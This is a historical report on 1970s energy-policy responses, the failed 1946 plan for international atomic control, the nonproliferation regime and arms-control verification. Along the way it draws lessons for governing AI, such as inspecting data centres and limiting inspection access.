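Existing tools don't fully explain how governments responded, because American institutions changed little between 1973 and 1979, yet in 1979 Carter decided to phase out oil price controls. In *Market solutions for state problems*, Ikenberry traces that decision through a series of earlier attempts, beginning with a failed effort to organize importers into a cartel. Experience and the preferences of particular leaders mattered too. Still, the powers a government already holds are a practical starting point for guessing how it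 will react to a sudden shock from a new technology.

### When oil became cheap again

The long decline in oil prices from 1982 led to the end of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which President Reagan signed a bill to abolish in December 1985. People sometimes blame the price collapse in which crude oil lost more than half its value, but that happened in the first months of 1986, after the bill was signed.

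Cheap oil hurt other programmes more when more of their cost was still to come. France had already built or started most of its reactors, and they cost little to run, so it had no reason to stop. The American oil reserve became cheaper to fill. But carmakers faced buyers who no longer cared much about mileage, and the US government lowered the fuel economy standard for new cars to 26 miles per gallon for several years. Japan's progress on energy efficiency also slowed sharply.

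Danish turbine makers had been selling heavily to California, and they suffered when tax credits for wind power there expired at the end of 1985. Vestas, now one of the world's largest turbine manufacturers, went bankrupt the next year. When oil prices fell, Denmark raised energy taxes so that consumers would still have a reason to save energy. The policy was unpopular but coherent, and few other governments did the same.

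### Did policy help, or did prices do the work?

Critics of government action have a strong case on the American record. Buyers turned away from big cars so quickly that General Motors and Chrysler were temporarily closing 18 assembly plants in December 1973, two years before Congress passed any mileage standard. An article on Econlib calls the oil shortages "a case study of public policy gone wrong". The historian Meg Jacobs told a forum in 2016 that the greatest legacy of the 1970s may be public doubt that government can manage energy at all, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US energy policy moves in ’70s weren’t complete mistakes, speakers say* (2016).

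But prices alone don't explain which responses survived after 1986. New American cars kept most of their gains in mileage through years of cheap petrol, which suggests that fuel-economy standards kept mileage from falling. Buyers also moved to larger vehicles that the law classed as light trucks and held to looser standards, which also suggests that the rules for cars had some effect. France's reactors and Denmark's turbines would have been hard to finance at the oil prices of the 1990s.

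Research has a better record than construction. At the same forum, Jan Mares, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, reported that the department had spent $256 billion on research and development between 1978 and 2015, in 2016 dollars. The National Research Council had studied some of the department's research programmes and found that their benefits exceeded their costs. Mares argued that funding early research had worked better than backing a single project that used an immature technology. He was not a neutral judge, having helped to run the department, but the record of the synthetic fuels programme supports his argument.

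Nobody can completely separate the effects of prices and policy, because high prices made people save energy and also persuaded parliaments to pass laws. The evidence best supports the view that prices worked quickly where governments let them, and that policy mattered most for projects that took longer to build than the high prices lasted.

### Haste and immature technology

Governments acted quickly in the successes as well as the failures. Messmer's plan was hasty, and parliament barely debated it, but unlike the synthetic fuels programme, it used reactors that already worked. France had much worse results when it tried a more advanced design with Superphénix, a large reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used, and the government closed it in 1998. The United States spent $1.7 billion on a similar project at Clinch River, Tennessee, before Congress cancelled it, according to the Cato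 Institute's *Energy Subsidies*.

With a fast-changing technology, a government in a hurry can therefore safely order more of something that works. If nobody yet knows what will work, it does better to pay for information and make its targets easy to revise. Mares similarly concluded from the Synthetic Fuels Corporation that government-funded bodies need frequent review. For AI, this is a reason not to write a single technical number into a treaty and never revise it. Acting early can still make sense, since the petroleum reserve was useful only because governments had filled it before they needed it.

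### Four energy lessons for AI

In 2026, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, published an article that applied lessons from energy policy to AI. The lessons come mostly from the past twenty years of energy and climate policy rather than from the 1970s, and they concern what the United States should do at home.

The article begins by borrowing the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument about climate change, that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action. This is reasoning about risk, and no past policy proves or disproves it. The author admits not knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. The argument can support taking precautions, but it can't show which ones would work.

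The advice on data centres has more direct evidence behind it. Communities often accept mines, oil wells and solar farms when they have a say and receive jobs or tax revenue. One solar project in Indiana met strong opposition at first and now pays millions of dollars in taxes and land leases. Local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in data centres, by one count the article cites. Many of the complaints are the same, so the comparison is fairly sound, but a few successful projects don't show how often such payments fail to win people over.

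The author also proposes taxing AI profits and investing some of the money in a permanent public fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil revenue. Those funds show that governments can save a windfall. They are weaker evidence that a government could collect one from AI, because a software company, unlike an oilfield, can often move to a country with lower taxes.

The last lesson is to prepare for job losses with measures such as wage insurance and retraining. It draws on research into coal, oil and gas communities, which the author has studied for years. That research identifies sensible options, but the author concedes that governments have not used many of them, so there is little experience of how they would work nationally. The author also forecasts that AI could displace workers much faster than earlier economic changes did, but calls this judgement "somewhat amateur".

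## Why did international control of atomic energy fail in 1946 and partly succeed later?

The State Department asked a group of American advisers how the world could have atomic energy without an arms race. In March 1946 they predicted that countries would compete far more fiercely for its raw materials than they did for oil. They wanted an international body to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, which was far more drastic than anything the oil importers agreed to in 1974. The United States put a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Over the next thirty years governments settled for much weaker controls, most of which still exist.

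### A plan to own the dangerous part

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first test of a bomb, that only international control could prevent an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how similar ideas became American policy within about eighteen months. By November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organizer, had a plan in stages. Countries would share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and only at the end would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets. He took a modified version of Bush's plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy.

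Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to decide what the United States should propose. Its consultants, led by Robert Oppenheimer, first considered inspection but soon decided that it couldn't work alone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) explains that making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much the same steps for most of the process. If governments could do all this work themselves and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to watch everything and guess at motives. The report cites an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists wouldn't want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own wouldn't recognize a new method of making bomb material.

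So the consultants changed what inspectors would look for. An Atomic Development Authority would carry out all the "intrinsically dangerous" work, which meant mining uranium, producing *fissile material* (the uranium or plutonium that can explode in a bomb) and studying atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and run safer reactors under licence, according to the plan's summary on Atomic Archive. Having an enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would no longer need to know why a government had one.

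The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government could still seize those on its own territory, but everyone would notice, and other countries would have plants on theirs. The plan would therefore give warning of a seizure but couldn't prevent one. It also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which the consultants mistakenly believed would stop anyone from using it in a weapon. As a result, the activities they left to governments were less safe than they thought.

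### Who would take the irreversible step first?

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch kept international control of the dangerous plants but left mining and refining mainly to private industry. He also added punishment for violations, which he described as central in his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Countries would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

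The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits. The United States would hand over its activities in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working. Oppenheimer's group had also planned for the United States to give up its bombs late in the process. In the section on the transition in Atomic Archive's text, the group assured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down partway.

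Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Baruch wanted information about both before deciding whether to go on with the deal. If the deal collapsed after the survey, the Soviet Union could not take back what it had revealed, while the United States would still have its bombs.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

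| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | An international authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Punishment | Other countries respond to a seizure as they choose | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each country's own courts, and the veto still applies |
| American bombs | Go late in the transition | Go once the controls work | Go within three months of the treaty taking force |

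Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Each government asked the other to take the irreversible step first.

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, but they would come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them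 in the Security Council, although token talks continued. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Explaining the failure

The veto caused the loudest dispute, and according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's document archive, the Soviet Union abstained because it would not give up the veto. But Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw at the time that a veto could not really protect a violator, because if a country broke a treaty this important, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The Soviets had a better reason to care about it, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The adviser who urged Molotov to accept inspection also expected any controlling body to be American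 in practice.

A fairer order of steps might have helped, but it's hard to find one that would have satisfied both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed in 2020. Inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb programme also shows an enemy where to attack. The Soviet Union had reason to fear such an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 atomic bombs, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew little about Soviet facilities. Secrecy therefore protected the Soviet Union, and the Baruch Plan would have removed that protection while the United States still had its bombs.

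Mistrust was also growing for other reasons. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the West had discovered Soviet atomic spies. The United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet army stayed in Europe, so many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter an invasion.

There is also good evidence that neither government much wanted an agreement. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. In Washington, many officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946 Truman's government had lost whatever hope it had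 of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, so removing any one of its causes would probably not have produced a deal. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and that a single episode can't establish a general rule. Still, the most basic cause seems to be the lack of a real wish to agree, because it came first and redrafting could not have fixed it. The other causes added to it. For example, Stalin saw inspection as a threat to his country and his rule, so he had little reason to want a treaty that depended on it.

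### Smaller bargains

By 1953 both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, so a plan to prevent that was pointless. In December Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. The nuclear powers would each give some uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would lend it out for medicine, farming and electricity. Each kilogram they gave would be one less for weapons. Molotov objected the following year that reactors would spread the means of making bombs, and he was right about the physics, since a reactor running on uranium produces plutonium.

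The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but its bank of nuclear material was little used because suppliers preferred to make their own deals with customers they chose. The agency was far weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and it could inspect only what a government or supplier placed under its safeguards. Its board could report violations to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members could still veto action there. The agency's statute also required it to promote atomic energy, so it encouraged countries to build the same kinds of facilities it was responsible for inspecting.

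This promotion carried a proliferation risk. *Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Some may have asked for reactors because they were already thinking about bombs, so the help didn't necessarily create their interest in weapons, but it did at least train their scientists.

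The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries benefits in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire one and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help with it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice. The treaty was initially set to last 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. About 190 states have joined.

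The Soviet Union could accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because the main burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had to expose their own programme and trust the other. The treaty let both keep their weapons without opening their arsenals to inspectors. Both also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. This unequal treatment helped the two powers agree, but it has been the main source of resentment towards the treaty ever since.

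In May 1974 India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The test showed how easily a buyer could get round the system. Seven exporting countries then began to meet in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its rules in 1978. Members sell reactors, fuel and certain equipment only under IAEA safeguards, and they take special care over enrichment and *reprocessing*, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel.

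The group coordinates sellers, much as the International Energy Agency coordinates buyers, and it addressed the same temptation to undercut one another. Its members included France, which did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so a supplier could help enforce the treaty without signing it. The group has no treaty or court of its own. It now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so governments can make exceptions to the rules when enough of them want to. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, it exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement that buyers put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

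### Nine states instead of twenty

President John F. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six or seven that year, depending on whether one counts India, which had conducted a single test. There are nine today. Robert McNamara's forecast from the same period was just as far off.

These forecasts are a generous standard for judging the controls, because McNamara was listing countries that could build a bomb and might want one, and Kennedy was arguing for a test ban. The comparison shows that something held countries back, but not that the treaty did. The table lists the main cases in which the controls failed or did not apply.

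| State | Position under the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Probably armed since about 1967 |
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six bombs and dismantled them before joining |
| Iraq | Member | Hid a large programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war |
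| Libya | Member | Bought enrichment equipment secretly, then gave it up |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Tested in 2006 |
| Iran | Member | Hid enrichment work until 2002; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 |

Of the roughly 185 states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to go without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has built them. But most of those states never wanted a bomb or could not have made one, so the treaty may largely have attracted states that would have gone without one anyway, an effect von Stein calls screening.

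Looking only at countries that tried to build a bomb is more informative. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven states that launched serious weapons programmes before 1970, all of which succeeded, and ten that launched them later, of which only three succeeded. If the start date had made no difference, the chance that all seven early programmes would be among the ten successes would be 120 in 19,448, or about 0.6%. So weapons programmes almost certainly became less likely to succeed, even as the relevant science became easier to find.

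The IAEA's record is mixed. It now applies safeguards in more than 180 states. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years while secret work went on elsewhere, partly because they had no regular right to inspect undeclared sites. They did much better in North Korea, where their measurements in 1992 showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. But detection did not stop the programme. The agency could report its findings to other governments, which then had to decide what to do.

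### What else held countries back?

Hymans mostly blames bad management for the failure of later nuclear weapons programmes. Many belonged to dictators who bullied their scientists and rewarded loyalty over competence, and the work stalled. If he is right, some of the countries that failed to build a weapon would have failed even without a treaty.

Making fissile material is hard even for a well-run programme. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and it is hard to separate because it behaves chemically like the rest. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. Getting that much takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and more in practice because no plant recovers all the uranium-235. The early enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world. Gas centrifuges later made enrichment much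 cheaper and easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Technical difficulty therefore explains less of why countries refrain from building bombs today than it did in 1960.

American protection mattered most for the countries best able to build a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had hostile nuclear neighbours and advanced or fast-growing industries. Each could rely on the United States to defend it but stood to lose that protection if it pursued a bomb. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant while secretly working on a weapon. It cancelled the purchase after the US government threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk. American pressure also twice stopped Taiwan's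 weapons programme.

Such pressure can look less effective than it is. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued that governments that depend on the United States usually give way when threatened with sanctions or never start a nuclear weapons programme. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mostly on governments that have already decided to bear them, such as Pakistan's, and those sanctions tend to fail. Anyone who studied only the sanctions that were imposed would conclude that sanctions are useless, which is another case of selection bias.

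The treaty probably helped these other causes to work, though nobody can say by how much. A government is more willing to go without a bomb if inspectors regularly report on its neighbours. The treaty also gave the United States a standard to appeal to when it pressed an ally, and it made secret work riskier because discovery would cause a scandal. Israel, India and Pakistan wanted the bomb enough to stay out of the treaty, which could not stop them. The treaty seems to have had the most effect on states that were capable of building a bomb but undecided, such as Sweden, which had done years of weapons research before it signed in 1968.

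### Arms control in 2026

The nuclear powers' half of the bargain is in a poor state. The United States and Russia cut their stockpiles dramatically after the Cold War through a series of bilateral treaties (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The last of these treaties, the 2010 New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads (RAND, *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026), but it expired on 5 February 2026.

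President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year while the two sides negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump declined and called for a new treaty, which his officials want China to join. For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, American diplomats insisted on a passage criticizing Iran, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Those facilities were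 under IAEA safeguards. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) is scathing about the promise, noting that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations that it considers unfair. China has perhaps 600 warheads, while the other two have several thousand each. A freeze would preserve their lead,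 while an equal ceiling would let China expand its arsenal to that limit.

### What the bargain needed

Control depended on a scarce material, but officials in 1946 misjudged which one. The United States tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union could not make do with the ore it had. Uranium turned out to be common, and the bottleneck was the plants that turned it into explosive material. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials unevenly spread around the world. Controlling those techniques has proved at least as useful as controlling the ore. Fissile material has stayed scarce enough to withhold, and inspectors can measure it by weight.

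Scarcity would have helped little if dozens of countries had sold the equipment. Seven governments could draw up export rules in 1975 because together they supplied nearly everything a newcomer needed. Khan's network did so much damage because it was a supplier that none of them controlled.

Fear also helped, but only when both sides feared the same thing. In 1946 many Americans were terrified of atomic war, while Stalin seems to have worried more about being without a bomb. By the 1960s the American and Soviet governments both feared a world with twenty nuclear powers, and they could cooperate to prevent it while remaining enemies.

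The reward for countries that forgo nuclear weapons is the least certain requirement. The treaty offers them civilian technology, and many governments might not have signed without that offer, but only about thirty countries have ever operated nuclear power stations. For a country like South Korea, an American promise of defence was worth far more than a research reactor. That promise isn't in the treaty, and a later American government can withdraw it. South Korean politicians have openly debated building a bomb in recent years, partly because they doubt that the United States would still risk its own cities to defend South Korea.

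## How can rivals check that a limit is being kept?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering to let foreign inspectors into his country two or three times a year to check a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven visits, and the two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that called for inspectors.

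### Seven inspections or three

Scientists can't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using distant seismographs. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. But some tremors would remain unexplained, and the United States wanted to inspect a share of them on site.

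Dean (1963), the American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* how the United States had calculated the number of inspections it wanted. The Americans asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such tremors a year in their country, and American scientists counted up to 100, which gave 12 to 20 inspections. In late 1962 Dean lowered the request to between eight and ten, citing American research on detection. By 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain were asking for seven, along with seven automatic seismic stations, according to a document from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

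To estimate how much the extra visits would have helped, suppose that 60 earthquakes a year look suspicious and that a cheating country hides tests among them. Assume also that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognize a test when they visit its site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 37% |
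| 7 | 11% | 68% |
| 20 | 33% | 97% |

Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious sites first. The right number of visits depends on what a government fears. Seven would probably expose a long series of tests, but even 20 would probably miss a single one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the arithmetic supports this.

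Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections caused the Soviets such difficulty. One reason, Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs, was that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

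A misunderstanding made things worse, because Dean had discussed the number of visits with a Soviet deputy minister without an interpreter, and the Soviets came away thinking the United States would accept between two and four. Khrushchev therefore thought he was meeting an American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him there was no such offer. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits, as the American envoy reported in a telegram that the State Department later published.

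Besides the inspection dispute, a complete test ban faced opposition from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Their opposition could have led the Senate to reject it. Under the limited treaty, both countries made underground testing routine.

### Two kinds of checking

According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), people who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history often confuse two activities. IAEA safeguards cover civilian industry inside a state, while arms control verification is how states check each other's weapons.

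Safeguards resemble an audit. A plant's operator reports how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors take their own measurements and work out whether any has gone missing:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The measured amount of nuclear material never exactly matches the records, because no measurement is perfect. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. So inspectors also rely on cameras and seals, which can show that somebody has moved material even when the amount is too small to show up in the measurements.

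Verification varies among arms control agreements because the parties to each one decide what to count and who may inspect it. They may admit inspectors to a weapons factory, or they may rely entirely on distant instruments, as in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The distinction matters for proposals to copy the IAEA. An agency that audited commercial data centres could find out whether companies were keeping to their licences. It would not tell the United States whether the Chinese army was training a powerful model at a secret site, or tell China whether the Pentagon was doing so. The IAEA doesn't monitor the nuclear powers' military programmes for one another either.

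### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how two rivals can inspect each other's weapons work without having full access to it. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles sat on trucks that could move at night, which made them harder to watch by satellite than missiles in fixed silos.

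In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials then realized that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories either, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. This account comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the fullest study of the problem.

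When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans looked for less intrusive methods. One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the SS-25, which the Soviets could keep, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes. The solution was to station inspectors with a sensor outside one Soviet missile factory. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

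Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous. They decided that their generals were resisting it largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but wouldn't alter the balance of power.

The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The inspections had worked as designed, but they ended before the disputed missile appeared.

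### Measuring each other's explosions

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had first suggested 75, but the Defense Secretary insisted on 150, probably because it interfered less with American weapons programs. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two countries spent the next sixteen years arguing about whether anyone could measure if tests stayed within the limit.

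Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

The American values for A and B came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. In regions with cooler rock, the same explosion looks bigger. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 came out at 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. Soviet test sites also had cooler rock, so without a correction the United States would overestimate the size of Soviet tests and see violations that hadn't happened.

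In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Even with the best correction, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests were above the limit, but no more than chance would explain. If a country tests at exactly the limit, errors in measurement will put about half the estimates above it.

The treaty called for both sides to exchange data from past tests to settle the correction, but only after they ratified it. American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements, and without ratification there was no data exchange to resolve those doubts.

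The United States and the Soviet Union settled the dispute by measuring two explosions together. The United States preferred CORRTEX, a method that estimates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred seismographs. In December 1987 they agreed to allow either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In the Joint Verification Experiments, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that Americans involved in the preparations saw Soviet yields and geological samples for the first time. The treaty finally took effect in December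 1990.

Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the real problem. They argue that officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty to put off a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that opposed testing, so this isn't a neutral account, but the speed of the solution supports it, since both governments' scientists needed less than a year once the governments wanted an answer.

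The leader of the Soviet technical team thought the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years to protect warheads and nuclear material from theft. A similar American exchange with China lasted only from 1994 to 1999. Its purpose was to improve security rather than share weapon designs, but it ended amid a political controversy in Washington over alleged Chinese theft of nuclear secrets.

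### Enough access, but not too much

Inspections could dispel the fear of cheating, so that fear doesn't fully explain why countries so rarely limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are themselves dangerous because they can reveal information that helps a rival attack. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this in 1946, when the United States proposed international nuclear inspections under the Baruch Plan.

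In their model, a country that might arm bargains repeatedly with a rival that monitors it. The main result is that a deal that needs inspections is possible only if some level of access meets two conditions. It must make the chance of catching a cheat high enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

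In a hypothetical case, a country gains 30 units if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if its rival catches it. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%. The rival's satellites and spies alone provide a 20% chance, so inspections must raise the total to at least 60%.

The rival gets 40 units from keeping the agreement and 10 from breaking it to attack or race ahead. Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they also reveal secrets that make breaking the agreement more attractive. If each percentage point of detection that inspections add is worth half a unit to a rival that breaks the agreement, the agreement stays safe until detection reaches 80%. By then inspections have added 60 points, so breaking the agreement is worth 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 units, the same as keeping it. If each added point is worth a whole unit, the agreement stops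 being safe at 50%.

| Situation | Detection needed | Detection still safe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets near the weapons | 60% | Up to 80% | Agreement with inspections |
| Many secrets near the weapons | 60% | Up to 50% | No agreement |
| Satellites alone reach 60% | 60% | No inspections needed | Agreement without inspections |

A bigger prize for cheating raises the first threshold. If success were worth 180 units instead of 30, detection would have to reach 90%, and even the country with few secrets couldn't safely allow that much.

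In these cases, rivals agreed to limits when they could check them without revealing too much about their own forces. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They couldn't agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting missiles failed in 1964, but satellites later allowed the two countries to limit missiles in silos. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty became possible when negotiators found a way for inspections to reveal less about permitted weapons.

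Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To be sure that Iraq was hiding nothing, the inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to help it do so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

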